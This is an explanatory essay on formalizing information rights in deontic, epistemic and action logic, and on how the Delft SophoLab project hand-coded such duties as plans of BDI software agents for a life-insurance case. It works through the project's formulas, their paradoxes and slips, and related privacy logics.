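# Implementing logics of obligation and knowledge in software agents that handle information rights

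## The problem, the logic and the agent software

Information rights are rights to know, disclose, withhold or control the use of information. Examples include a patient's right to see a medical file and an author's right to decide who may copy a manuscript. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to express such rights, and the duties that go with them, in a formal logic, and then to implement that logic in software agents, which are programs that hold beliefs, pursue goals and exchange messages with other programs. They hope that a program handling personal data could itself work out who may receive the data. One detailed attempt, made at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands between 2002 and 2007, used an application for life insurance as its test case.

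### An application for life insurance

Wiegel's *SophoLab* (2007) describes an insurance application involving five people. The applicant fills in a form with three parts: personal details, the product requested and a medical questionnaire. The first two parts go to an administrative employee. The questionnaire goes separately to a medical underwriter, who judges the health risk against the company's acceptance policy and, if necessary, consults the insurer's physician. If the questionnaire leaves out facts the insurer needs, the insurer may request them from the applicant's own doctor, the attending physician, only with the applicant's written consent. This consent covers only a concrete question about particular sections of the questionnaire, not the rest of the patient's file.

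Each of the five is allowed to know different things, and the division is not always obvious. The administrative employee, for instance, has the right to decide on acceptance but not to use the medical data.

This arrangement can fail without any bad will. An applicant may put the questionnaire in the wrong envelope, so that the administrative employee reads about a heart condition. The insurer may ask about an illness that the consent does not cover. The case is harder when an attending physician, while answering a permitted question, sees that the applicant has given false information about something else. The physician has a duty both to tell the truth and to protect the patient's privacy.

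A careful person could settle any one of these questions, but there are many of them. In *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics*, van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) gave this as the reason for using a computer. They argued that reasoning about a single employee may be trivial, but an organization may have hundreds of employees and thousands of clients, each with their own duties, permissions and sources of misinformation, which makes "manual" reasoning unmanageable.

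Wiegel's small case has five roles, six items of data, three settings in which someone may use them, and six things that a role may have a right or duty to do, which together give 540 separate questions. A person could still write down the answers by hand. The number of routes along which information can travel grows much faster. Among five people who can all talk to one another, there are 16 routes from one given person to another that pass through nobody twice. Wiegel also describes a mortgage tied to a life insurance policy, in which he counts twenty people and offices, and the same calculation there gives about 17 quadrillion routes. Nobody would ever take most of them, but a rule that a medical fact must not reach the marketing staff has to hold on every route that remains open.

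Wiegel also worries that organizations split up information that people handed over as a whole, with a certain understanding of what it was for. The parts go to different departments, but nobody wrote the original conditions with the parts in mind. Moral rules that work between two individuals may therefore need changing before they work in an organization.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

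Van den Hoven and Lokhorst noticed that people use the same words for duty, action and knowledge in disputes over privacy, intellectual property, equal access to information and the duty to inform. Philosophical logic already had a theory of each of these three concepts, and they proposed using the theories together as deontic epistemic action logic (DEAL).

Deontic logic, the logic of duty, has one basic operator, O. Placed in front of a sentence A it gives OA, "it is obligatory that A". If A stands for "the underwriter keeps the file confidential", then OA means that this is the underwriter's duty. Permission (P) and prohibition (F) need nothing new beyond the sign ¬, which means "not":

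PA = ¬O¬A

FA = O¬A

An act A is permissible (PA) if there is no duty to refrain from it, and forbidden (FA) if there is such a duty. Negating PA gives ¬¬O¬A, which simplifies to O¬A, the definition of FA, so whatever is not permissible is forbidden. This can cause problems for privacy, because a program that treats every unlisted duty as absent will permit any act whose prohibition was left out by mistake.

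*The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, by Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, gives the usual account of when a formula such as OA is true. Its truth depends on a collection of ideal alternatives to the actual situation. OA is true if A holds in all of those alternatives, PA if A holds in at least one, and FA if A holds in none.

OA does not imply A, because the actual situation need not be one of the ideal ones. This suits Meyer and colleagues, who are interested in rules that people can break. A borrower ought to return a library book within three weeks, but the library cannot control whether they do. Its information system must therefore be able to record an overdue book as a violation and attach a fine to it, rather than treat lateness as impossible.

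A less welcome consequence of the standard system is that duties can never conflict. The system assumes that there is always at least one ideal alternative, and A cannot be both true and false in that alternative, so OA and O¬A can never hold together. Meyer and colleagues count this among the paradoxes of deontic logic and remark that it is plainly out of line with daily life. The attending physician who has discovered a false answer, for example, has conflicting duties. The Delft group did not change the logic to allow such conflicts, but left them to be resolved in the software.

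### Knowledge, belief and action

Epistemic logic supplies two more operators. K<sub>a</sub>A means that agent a knows that A, and B<sub>a</sub>A means that agent a believes that A. K<sub>a</sub>A implies that A is true, but an agent can believe something false. An underwriter who trusts a false questionnaire may believe that the applicant has never smoked, but she cannot know it if he has. The difference matters when someone has a duty to inform, because a convincing falsehood produces belief without fulfilling the duty.

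The operator for action is STIT, short for "sees to it that". The formula [a STIT: A] means that agent a brings it about that A. If A stands for "the light is on", the formula means that a switches the light on. It specifies the result but not the movements a makes to reach it. It also implies success, so if the formula is true, the light is on.

The operator O alone is not enough, because "it ought to be that the patient knows the diagnosis" assigns the duty to nobody. Putting STIT inside the obligation assigns it to a particular agent. Philosophers distinguish between what ought to be and what someone ought to do, and Meyer and colleagues think the difference is deep enough to require two logics. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst use one language and write duties in the form O[a STIT: A]. They also point out that, in the theory of STIT, one agent cannot see to it that a different agent sees to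 something. This principle fits the insurance case, where the insurer's physician can ask the attending physician for a disclosure but cannot perform it for her.

Wiegel combines all of this in a formula for a physician's duty to inform:

∀x ∀y (Physician(y, x) → O [y STIT: K<sub>x</sub> A(x)])

The signs ∀x and ∀y mean "for every x" and "for every y". Physician(y, x) means that y is the physician of x, and the arrow means "if … then". O means "it is obligatory that" and applies to the contents of the square brackets. Inside the brackets, y STIT means "y sees to it that", K<sub>x</sub> means "x knows that", and A(x) is some statement A about x. The whole formula means that physicians must inform their patients: for every x and every y, if y is the physician of x, then it is obligatory that y sees to it that x knows that A is true of x.

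Wiegel explains the formula as a physician's duty to inform the patient of any fact, but the formula does not require A to be true. Suppose A is "has diabetes" and the patient does not have it. The formula then obliges the physician to see to it that she knows she has diabetes. Since knowledge implies truth, he could comply only by causing her to have diabetes. Adding A(x) to the conditions before the arrow easily fixes this, because the duty then arises only when the statement is true.

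A stranger problem remains after the remedy. Suppose that the patient does have diabetes, so that it is obligatory that she know it. Whatever she knows is true, and in standard deontic logic every logical consequence of something obligatory is also obligatory. Hence it is obligatory that she have diabetes. Meyer and colleagues list this inference, from OKA to OA, as the paradox of epistemic obligation, and illustrate it with a person who ought to know that his or her spouse is committing adultery. The paradox does no harm in the Delft software, because Wiegel used the logic only to specify what the programs should do and translated the formulas into code by hand, so no program there draws consequences from them. Anyone who gave the formulas to an automatic theorem prover would have to deal with the paradox.

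### Beliefs, desires and plans

The agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which originates in the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work on practical reasoning. Beliefs are what an agent takes to be true, desires are what it would like to bring about, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. The model includes intentions as a separate category because a reasoner with limited time cannot reconsider every option at each step. Software engineers adopted the model to organize programs. Wiegel worked with JACK, an extension of the Java programming language built around it.

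Three components of such a program recur throughout the Delft work, and a commuter whose train is cancelled can illustrate them. The cancellation notice is an *event*, something that calls for a response. Her *belief set* contains the stored facts she goes by: today is Tuesday, the bus runs on weekdays, and the bicycle has a flat tire. She has two *plans* for a cancelled train, each a sequence of steps. She can walk to the stop and take the bus, or fetch the bicycle and ride. Each plan has a context condition, a test that must come out true before she may use the plan. The bus plan requires a weekday, and the bicycle plan requires sound tires. Only the bus plan passes, so she commits to it and, in the model's terms, forms an intention. If the tires had been sound, both plans would have applied, and she would have needed another way to choose between them. JACK handles such choices with meta-level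 plans, which are plans about plans.

In JACK, a desire is a special type of event. Her wish to get to work triggers the same search for a suitable plan as the notice about the train does. Several plans can handle the same event, but each plan handles only one type of event.

A programmer has to decide what a missing entry in the belief set means. Suppose nothing is stored about whether the tire is flat. Under a closed-world assumption, a missing statement counts as false, so the commuter concludes that the tire isn't flat and sets off for the shed. Under an open-world assumption, the same statement counts as unknown. The choice matters much more when the missing entry concerns an applicant's heart disease than when it concerns a bicycle tire.

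The Delft agents also lose the logic's distinction between knowledge and belief, because they store both in a single belief set. Wiegel calls the distinction gradual and puts it outside the scope of the work. This simplification is understandable, but it removes the link between knowledge and truth, so the program treats a stored falsehood exactly like a stored fact. In practice, the duty to make a patient *know* something becomes only a duty to send her a message.

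The BDI model also lacks a concept of duty. It represents what an agent wants but not what the agent ought to do, so Wiegel extended it with DEAL. JACK had no ready-made component for obligations either, so he had to build them from events and plans.

### The Delft project and its aim

DEAL appeared in 2002 in the journal *Metaphilosophy*. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst's motto was privacy through technology, not through legislation. They took it from a report of the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which had borrowed it from the cypherpunks, activists for privacy through cryptography. They expected theorem provers for modal logic to serve this purpose one day, but admitted that the existing ones were extremely user-unfriendly. Wiegel, who had degrees in economics and philosophy, had built a computer model of utilitarian voters and wanted a general way to run such experiments. He chose DEAL as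 his modelling language and JACK as his software, which a director at the financial company ING paid for. In 2005 the three men presented an executable version of DEAL, applied to the life-insurance case, at a conference on computer ethics. It became a chapter of Wiegel's doctoral thesis, *SophoLab*, which he defended at Delft on 7 May 2007.

Wiegel describes the intended kind of agent using a classification by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College who sat on his doctoral committee. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right amount, have moral considerations built into their design. Explicit ethical agents can process ethical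 information about a variety of situations, determine what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

For information rights, the important distinction is between implicit and explicit agents. A database that has no command for sending medical files to the marketing department is an implicit agent. It complies with a moral rule because of how it was built, but it has no representation of the rule and could not explain it. An explicit agent, in Moor's phrase, acts from ethics and not merely according to it. Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents because such machines would be sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. Wiegel adopts the same target and expects an explicit agent to make moral judgments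 and give some account of how it reached them.

The Delft agents may not meet that standard, despite the stated aim. In their simplest form, they cannot ignore an obligation, because the plan runs whenever the event occurs and the conditions are true. By Wiegel's definition, an agent is implicit if its design prevents it from violating a rule. He concedes that this simplest version is "very limited" and perhaps not very interesting from a moral point of view. The claim to have built more than an implicit agent depends on how the agents choose when several obligations apply at once.

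## Writing duties and information rights as formulas

An agent can choose between obligations only after somebody has written them down. For the insurance case, Wiegel first drew up a table showing who may or must do what with a given kind of data, and then wrote the rules behind it as formulas of DEAL. An insurance manager can check the table by reading it. The formulas are harder to read, but their consequences can be worked out exactly, and Wiegel cannot have wanted some of them.

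### The role-rights table

The table starts from three lists. The first contains the five roles, and the second contains six items of data: the client's general details, the product requested, the medical information, the insurer's acceptance policy, the written consent, and the insurer's question to the attending physician. The third contains the spheres. A sphere is a setting in which someone gives information, and the information may be used only in that setting. In the insurance case, the spheres are the decision on the application, the company's policy-making (which may use the data only in anonymized form), and the exchange with the attending physician under the client's consent.

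Wiegel fills in the table for one item, the client's medical data. He bases the entries on need and custom rather than deriving them from a moral theory.

| Role | Right to provide the data | Right to consent or delegate | Right to use the data | Duty to tell the truth | Duty to protect patient privacy | Right to decide on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
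| Administrative employee | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Medical underwriter | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Insurer's physician | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attending physician | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

This makes 30 entries. A table for each of the six items in each of the three spheres would bring the total to the 540 questions mentioned earlier. The total is the product of these counts, so a seventh item of data would add 90 entries and an eighth another 90. Wiegel says that complexity "grows exponentially" in such a case, but only the number of routes along which information can travel grows explosively, and the routes need no entries.

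The meaning of "No" depends on the column. Under a right, it is a prohibition, because in deontic logic whatever is not permissible is forbidden, while under a duty it only means that the duty is absent. For example, an administrative employee who has read a misdirected medical questionnaire may not use the information or pass it on, since she lacks both rights. But she has no duty to protect the patient's privacy, so nothing in the table requires her to forward the questionnaire to the medical department or report the mistake.

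The duty to tell the truth needs interpretation too. All five roles have it, but three of them have no right to provide medical data. If the duty meant that they must report the medical facts, those three would be obliged to do something forbidden to them. It makes better sense as a ban on deception, which leaves them free to say nothing:

¬A → F[y STIT: B<sub>z</sub> A]

If A is false, y must not see to it that z believes A. The duty to inform has a different form, O[y STIT: K<sub>z</sub> A], so someone has to decide whether a "yes" in this column stands for the prohibition or the duty.

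Wiegel's commentary also contradicts the table. He writes that only the client can grant certain rights or permissions to other roles, yet both physicians have a "yes" in the column for consenting and delegating. This is probably because the column combines two rights, a patient's right to consent to the release of a medical file and a physician's right to delegate work to an assistant. Wiegel explains elsewhere that the assistant then holds some of the physician's rights by proxy. With two columns, the commentary could be true of consent and the physicians could keep their "yes" for delegation. A programmer who coded the single column would allow the insurer's physician to consent to the release of the patient's file on the patient's behalf.

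### From the table to formulas

The table has no room for conditions. The attending physician has the right to provide medical data, but only with the patient's consent, and "yes" cannot express that. Formulas can. Besides the physician's duty to inform, which the previous section examined, Wiegel writes a rule that people may disclose facts about themselves:

∀x ∀y P[x STIT: K<sub>y</sub> A(x)]

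For every x and y, x may see to it that y knows that A is true of x. This rule lets patients tell anyone about their own health. But one fact can be about two people. A physician who treats a diabetic called Jones may disclose this under the rule because it is a fact about her, and doing so also reveals that Jones has diabetes. The notation A(x) shows that the statement mentions x, but not whose information it is.

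The ban on disclosure without consent is as follows, with ∧ for "and":

∀x ∀y ∀z (Physician(y, x) ∧ ¬Consent(x) → F[y STIT: K<sub>z</sub> A(x)])

If y is the physician of x and x has not consented, then y may not see to it that any person z knows that A is true of x. The thesis has Physician(x, y) in this formula, but its duty to inform uses Physician(y, x) to mean "y is the physician of x". Taken literally, the formula forbids patients to reveal facts about their physicians without their physicians' consent. A human reader corrects the slip without noticing it, but a program would apply the formula as written and protect the physician's information instead of the patient's.

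Consent(x) is also too coarse for the insurance case, where consent covers only a specific question. In the formula, x has either consented or not, so one signature would lift the ban for every fact and every recipient. A more suitable condition would be Consent(x, y, z, A), meaning that x consents to y telling z whether A.

Even with that change, the ban in Wiegel's formula would apply only to physicians who disclose information. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst had stated a broader rule in ordinary language, that without John's consent, Peter may not acquire information about John, or process or disseminate any he already has. Under their rule, an insurer that obtains information the consent does not cover also does wrong.

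His last formula concerns passing on a right:

P[x STIT: A] → P[x STIT: P[y STIT: A]]

Under this formula, if x may do A, then x may give y permission to do A. This is consistent with the principle that one agent cannot see to it that another agent sees to something, because x only creates a permission and y still has to act. However, the formula contradicts the table, which gives the underwriter the right to use the medical data but no right to delegate. The formula would let her extend her right of use to anybody, including the marketing department, and whoever received it could pass it on. The formula needs the further condition that x is entitled to delegate this particular right.

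### When the duty to inform meets the ban on disclosure

Wiegel's examples use a Dr. Elby and a patient called Drostel. Suppose that Drostel has diabetes, is Dr. Elby's patient, and has signed no consent form. Let D stand for "Drostel has diabetes", e for Dr. Elby and d for Drostel.

1. By the duty to inform, O[e STIT: K<sub>d</sub> D]. Dr. Elby must see to it that Drostel knows he has diabetes.
2. By the ban, F[e STIT: K<sub>z</sub> D] for every z, since Drostel has not consented.
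3. Drostel is one of the people z can stand for. Putting d for z gives F[e STIT: K<sub>d</sub> D], which by definition is O¬[e STIT: K<sub>d</sub> D].

The two rules require Dr. Elby to tell her patient Drostel his diagnosis and also forbid her to tell him. Standard deontic logic excludes conflicting duties, so lines 1 and 3 contradict each other and one of the assumptions must be dropped. If we keep both rules and the fact that Drostel is her diabetic patient, the only assumption left to drop is that he has not consented. A theorem prover could therefore infer that he has consented. Since Consent(d) lifts the ban for all recipients, this inference would also permit Dr. Elby to tell everyone else. If the program's premises included the absence of consent, they would be inconsistent, and in classical logic anything would follow from them.

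The repair is to exclude the patient from the recipients covered by the ban:

∀x ∀y ∀z (Physician(y, x) ∧ ¬Consent(x) ∧ z ≠ x → F[y STIT: K<sub>z</sub> A(x)])

When z is the patient, the condition z ≠ x is false and the ban doesn't apply. The duty to inform then stands unopposed.

In the repaired ban, z can also stand for the physician. The ban still forbids Dr. Elby to see to it that she herself knows Drostel has diabetes, which is what she does when she examines him. Examining a patient requires a different consent from the one a patient gives for release to an insurer, so examinations need their own rule. z can also stand for the physician's assistant, who cannot do the delegated work without seeing the file.

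Rewriting the ban does not settle the other conflict, in which the attending physician notices a false answer that the insurer has not asked about. Whether her duties conflict depends on what the duty to tell the truth means. If it only bans deception, she can stay silent and respect both the truth and her patient's privacy. However, Wiegel also considers an obligation to prevent falsehoods from persisting or spreading. Under that obligation she must speak, but privacy requires her to stay silent, even though both rules apply as intended.

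### The patient who ought to be ill

Lennart Åqvist described the paradox of epistemic obligation in 1967. Writing out the derivation line by line shows which principles it depends on.

1. [e STIT: K<sub>d</sub> D] → K<sub>d</sub> D. If Dr. Elby sees to it that Drostel knows, then he knows.
2. K<sub>d</sub> D → D. If he knows that he has diabetes, he has it.
3. [e STIT: K<sub>d</sub> D] → D, from lines 1 and 2.
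4. O([e STIT: K<sub>d</sub> D] → D), because standard deontic logic counts every logical truth as obligatory.
5. O[e STIT: K<sub>d</sub> D] → O D, because when an implication is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, its second part is too.
6. O[e STIT: K<sub>d</sub> D], the duty to inform.
7. O D. It ought to be the case that Drostel has diabetes.

Each step follows from a principle that looks reasonable on its own. A repair has to give up one of these principles, restrict which formulas can be written, or reword the duty.

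In *Privacy policies with modal logic*, Aucher, Boella and van der Torre (2010) follow the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda in restricting which formulas can be written. Their language has two kinds of formula. One describes circumstances, such as Drostel having diabetes. The other describes what somebody should ideally know, and only this kind may follow the sign O. "It ought to be that Drostel knows he has diabetes" is therefore a formula, but "it ought to be that Drostel has diabetes" is not, so nobody can derive it. The drawback is that the language can express only duties about knowledge. A physician's duty to treat the diabetes would need an additional kind of formula.

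Joris Hulstijn proposed in 2008 to reword the duty. Instead of having to make Drostel know *that* he has diabetes, the physician has to make him know *whether* he has it:

O[e STIT: (K<sub>d</sub> D ∨ K<sub>d</sub> ¬D)]

The same derivation now ends in O(D ∨ ¬D), where ∨ means "or". This means that Drostel ought either to have diabetes or not to have it, which is harmless because it is true of everybody. If Drostel has diabetes, the duty still requires that he know this, because he can know whether he has it only by knowing that he does. This wording also deals with the earlier problem that Wiegel's formula did not require A to be true. If Drostel is healthy, the physician fulfils her duty by telling him so.

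But Wiegel's rule covers any fact about the patient. Reworded in this way, it would oblige physicians to tell each patient about every disease the patient does *not* have. Someone has to limit it to a list of questions, such as those the patient has asked or those for which there is a test result.

A logician could instead give up the principle in line 5 that duties extend to everything that follows from them. This would also block many harmless inferences, such as inferring a duty to send the file from a duty to send the file and keep a copy. Weakening only the logic of action would not help, since the derivation's only assumption about action is that it succeeds.

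### Forbidden messages and forbidden knowledge

Wiegel's ban forbids a result, z coming to know something through the physician's action, without mentioning letters or phone calls. The alternative is to forbid particular messages. Aucher, Boella and van der Torre (2011) compare the two approaches in *A Dynamic Logic for Privacy Compliance*, using a simple setting where a sender passes information from a database to a recipient.

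Rules about messages are easy to enforce, because a filter only has to check each outgoing message against a list of forbidden ones, but the list is hard to write. If the recipient must not learn someone's address, a filter that blocks the full address will still let through the street, house number and town in separate messages. A rule about knowledge, such as ¬P<sub>s</sub>K<sub>r</sub>a, is easier to write. It means that the sender s may not let the recipient r know the address a, whether through one message or several. This rule is harder to enforce, because before sending each message the program must calculate what the recipient would know after receiving it.

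In the main example, a server keeps a log of the websites each user has visited. To make the log anonymous, its administrators replace names with numbers. One file links users to numbers and another links numbers to websites. Either file alone is harmless, and the second is useful for statistics, but anyone who has both can work out who visited what. The privacy policy permits the recipient to know the first file, permits them to know the second, and forbids them to know which user visited which site. From this the logic derives that the server may send either file, but after sending one it may not send the other. A policy written as rules about messages would need one rule for each order of sending, and more rules for every other way of reconstructing the link, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

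An insurer faces the same problem when its policy-making department receives anonymized medical records from one colleague and a list of policyholders and their numbers from another. Aucher and colleagues assume that the recipient has only one source of information, so the program has a record of everything the recipient has learned, but the insurer's department has several sources. Neither colleague alone sees to it that the department knows who has a heart condition. Wiegel's ban concerns what a single physician brings about, so it would miss this case even if it applied to all employees. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst mention that logicians have extended STIT to joint action, but Wiegel's formulas do not use those extensions.

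Rules about knowledge also cannot fully replace rules about messages, because a person may be permitted to know something but not to receive it from just anyone. In their 2010 paper, Aucher and colleagues give the example of a patient who may know what is in her own medical file, although only a doctor may send it to her.

They also require the policy's author to specify what happens when no rule applies. Under an "open" policy, everything is forbidden unless a rule permits it, and under a "closed" policy, everything is permitted unless a rule forbids it. These names are the reverse of what one might expect. An open policy keeps a program from permitting an act just because someone forgot to forbid it, but a forgotten permission may keep a physician from information she needs.

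This logic can also describe what should happen after somebody breaks a rule. Aucher and colleagues can write a rule that if the recipient has learned something classified, the recipient must be told that it is classified. The role-rights table had no such rule to apply when the questionnaire arrived in the wrong envelope. With one, the insurer would have to tell the administrative employee that what she has read is confidential.

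Sometimes the rule itself must be kept secret. Aucher and colleagues imagine someone asking whether a certain person is a secret agent. If the reply is "I cannot tell you", the questioner can infer that the person is one, because otherwise the answer would have been "no". The policy therefore has to forbid the sender from revealing that the information is forbidden. Physicians have a similar reason to refuse unauthorized questions from insurers in the same words every time, because refusing only when there was something to hide would reveal that there was.

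### Different rights with the same name

So far "right" has meant several things. The client's right to disclose facts about himself is a permission. Wiegel rephrases the physician's duty to inform as the patient's right to know, so this right is a duty on the physician. The right to consent lets the patient change what the physician may do.

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld separated these meanings early in the twentieth century. A *claim-right* is a right that another person do something, which that person has a matching duty to do. A *freedom*, or privilege, to do something is the absence of a duty towards somebody not to do it. A *power* is the ability to change someone's duties or rights. An *immunity* protects its holder from such changes by others. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) gives an example from Hungary, where citizens have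 a "right to know" the assets of both members of parliament and local representatives. Members of parliament must publish a declaration whether or not anyone asks, so the citizen has a claim-right. Local representatives have to submit theirs for publication only if a citizen asks, so the citizen has a power.

Wiegel's formulas use P for both permissions and powers, which explains part of the trouble with passing on rights. Someone who is permitted to use a file does not necessarily have the power to authorize someone else to use it.

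Markovich and colleagues apply Hohfeld's distinctions to privacy. They write O<sub>a→b</sub> for a duty that a owes to b, and E<sub>a</sub> for "a sees to it that", an action operator with weaker rules than STIT. The sign ◇ means "it is possible that", so ◇K<sub>b</sub>φ means that b can come to know φ, i.e. has access to it. In the table, φ is a piece of information about a.

| What the right gives a | Formula | Kind of right |
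|---|---|---|
| A company c must enable a to deny b access to φ | O<sub>c→a</sub> E<sub>c</sub> ◇E<sub>a</sub> ¬◇K<sub>b</sub>φ | claim-right |
| a owes b no duty to give b access | ¬O<sub>a→b</sub> E<sub>a</sub> ◇K<sub>b</sub>φ | freedom |
| b cannot impose such a duty on a | ¬◇E<sub>b</sub> O<sub>a→b</sub> E<sub>a</sub> ◇K<sub>b</sub>φ | immunity |
| a can forbid b to give a third person c access | ◇E<sub>a</sub> O<sub>b→a</sub> ¬E<sub>b</sub> ◇K<sub>c</sub>φ | power |
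| c must let a know whether b has access | O<sub>c→a</sub>(E<sub>c</sub> K<sub>a</sub> ◇K<sub>b</sub>φ ∨ E<sub>c</sub> K<sub>a</sub> ¬◇K<sub>b</sub>φ) | claim-right |

The first right corresponds to a familiar idea of privacy as control over who has access. The freedom in the second row is weak by itself, because someone else might be able to impose the missing duty. The immunity in the third row prevents that. The power in the fourth row is for people who cannot keep others from knowing. Markovich and colleagues take this case from the philosopher Beate Rössler, and one example is a person with a disability whose helper inevitably sees private things. An insurance applicant is in a similar position, because the underwriter has to read the questionnaire and the applicant can control only whether it spreads further. For such cases, Markovich and colleagues add another power, to forbid the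 helper to mention to a what the helper has seen. The last row uses Hulstijn's "knowing whether" and so avoids Åqvist's paradox.

A company could grant one of these rights and deny the others. If it tells its customers exactly who has read their files, it satisfies the right in the last row, but the customers may still be unable to keep anyone out. A programmer therefore cannot tell which formula to implement from a requirement that software "respect the right to privacy". Markovich and colleagues present their formulas as a first step. They have not yet dealt with exceptions to the rights, and they leave out the details of context.

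Philosophers also disagree about whether privacy is only a matter of who knows what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* distinguishes "epistemic" accounts, which analyse privacy in terms of knowledge, from "cluster" accounts, which treat it as a group of related moral claims with no single core. The entry lists van den Hoven as a defender of the cluster view. His logic suits an epistemic account better, because it can express what people may know and tell but has no special means of expressing what they may do with the information afterwards.

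Wiegel treats the right to know as another wording of the physician's duty, which leaves out what the patient can do with that right. In *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023), Huimin Dong and colleagues make such rights part of an agent's planning. A patient with a right to his test results can plan to choose a treatment after the doctor has informed him. He can make this plan before he knows the results because he can count on the doctor's duty to inform him.

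### Spheres and contexts

Wiegel took the idea of spheres from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Walzer divides society into spheres, each of which distributes its own kind of good, such as political office or money. People may organize the distribution within a sphere freely, as long as nobody uses what they gain there to dominate another sphere. Politicians, for example, may not use their office to get ahead in trade. Wiegel applies this to information. What a patient tells a physician may not be used to assess the patient for insurance unless the patient explicitly agrees.

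Although Wiegel presents spheres as an extension of DEAL, the formulas he gives contain no symbol for them. In his software each item of data has a label for its sphere, and the program compares it with the use that a request is for. As a formula, the rule could be:

From(A, s) ∧ t ≠ s ∧ ¬Consent(x, A, t) → F[y STIT: Use(A, t)]

If x gave information A in sphere s and has not consented to its use in a different sphere t, then y may not see to it that anyone uses it in t. This rule covers the employee who sells medical data to a pharmaceutical firm for direct mailing, one of the failures Wiegel wants to prevent.

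It does not cover everything that goes wrong inside a sphere. The administrative employee and the underwriter both work on the application decision, so they are in the same sphere, but only the underwriter may use the medical data. The program must therefore check the role as well. Wiegel's spheres are also much smaller than Walzer's, closer to purposes within one company than to large areas of social life such as politics or trade.

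Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from a similar observation. As Markovich and colleagues summarize it, permission to access information holds for a particular context and aim. Someone may gladly disclose their HIV status on a dating app that anyone can join without agreeing that employers or insurers may have it. Markovich and colleagues cite a 6.2 million euro fine that the dating app Grindr received in 2021 for such a violation.

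Walzer and Nissenbaum explain the wrong differently. For Walzer, the danger is that an advantage gained in one sphere gives power in another, as when an insurer uses what a patient told its physician in confidence to set a higher premium. Nissenbaum asks whether the flow of information fits the norms of its context, and it can violate those norms even if nobody gains power from it. In the case of the misdirected questionnaire, the administrative employee gains nothing and the information never leaves the application process, but it has reached somebody in the wrong role.

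Adam Barth and colleagues turned contextual integrity into a formal language in 2006. According to Aucher and colleagues, the context in such rules is usually defined by the roles of the sender and the recipient, which is the check that a sphere label lacks. The language can also refer to earlier actions, so it can forbid sending the second file of the website log after the first has been sent. But it only expresses rules about messages, needs a separate rule for each order of sending, and treats norms as constraints that nobody can violate. An insurer would need another language to state what its staff should do after opening the wrong envelope.

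## Turning actors, information, acts and duties into code

JACK cannot run DEAL formulas. Wiegel names three ways to turn a logical specification into a running program: execute the formulas directly, compile them, or have a person translate them. He knew of no compiler for modal logic, which includes the operators O, K and STIT, and JACK's tools did not accept modal formulas, so he translated by hand. He had to decide for each operator what in the software would represent a duty, a belief or an act, and some of these decisions changed what the rules require.

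### What stands for what

| In the logic | In JACK | Example from the insurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Agent | the medical underwriter |
| Fact | Data field | "lungs: good" |
| Sphere | Label on the data, for comparison with the purpose of a request | the decision on the application |
| Knowledge or belief | Entry in a belief set | what the underwriter's agent has stored about an applicant |
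| Desire | Goal event | to get the application assessed |
| Intention | Plan that the agent has chosen | to consult the insurer's physician |
| Act (STIT) | Plan whose steps send messages or change belief sets | to answer the insurer's question |
| Duty | Plan that runs when an event occurs and certain conditions hold | to inform a patient about a test result |

Most of these pairs are unsurprising, since JACK's makers built it on the BDI model. But even the simplest requires the programmer to name a category that the logic leaves unnamed. To express Young(Andrew) in code, the programmer creates an agent called Andrew and sets its "seniority" field to "Young". A life insurance application is a set of such fields, containing personal, medical and product information. People have different rights to different parts of it, so a request for "the application" may have no single answer.

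Plans appear in three rows of the table. Wiegel writes that, from an engineer's point of view, an obligation is not fundamentally different from any other plan, because feeding a poor person and blowing one's nose are both sequences of actions. The moral difference lies in the information attached to the plan, such as its rank, and in how the agent reasons about it. As a result, nobody can print out a list of the insurance program's duties, and an auditor would have to read the plans to find them.

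Another chapter of the thesis describes a different design, which stores duties as entries in a belief set. Each entry has a name, a sphere, a formula, a plain-language description and a type, which records whether the duty concerns an act or a state. An insurance manager could read such a list, and a programmer could change it without rewriting any plans. But the agent must then solve the hard problem of recognizing which of its acts fall under which entry.

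### A duty as a plan

JACK runs a plan only if it first passes two tests. The relevance test checks whether the plan is meant for this sort of event; Wiegel's example is a patient's question to a physician. The context condition then checks the specific case, such as whether Drostel, who is asking, is one of Dr. Elby's patients.

The context condition can also find the people the plan applies to. If it contains variables, JACK searches a belief set for values that make the condition true and creates a copy of the plan for each. Wiegel's example is an agent that helps only members of its own tribe. If three members are in need, the agent has three copies of its helping plan, and it can run one, run them in turn until one succeeds, or run them all. This choice matters for a duty to inform, because if three people have a right to hear about a changed test result, an agent that stops after its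 first success leaves two of them uninformed.

The thesis illustrates a coded duty with a patient whose blood sugar is rising. Simplified, the listing reads:

```
plan InformMedical
    responds to:        HealthChange
    context condition:  value > 20
    steps:              inform the patient
```

The accompanying text says that the plan runs if the value is *below* a threshold. The code must be the correct version, since the danger here is high blood sugar. An agent built to match the text would send notices to patients with normal readings and none to those in danger.

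The formula for the duty, O[y STIT: K<sub>x</sub> A(x)], requires the physician to inform the patient of any fact, but the plan covers only readings above 20. The listing gives no unit. If the unit is millimoles per litre, which Dutch doctors use, 20 is far above the level at which they diagnose diabetes, and a patient with a reading of 12 would not be told. The formula would not help anyone find this mistake, because it contains no threshold.

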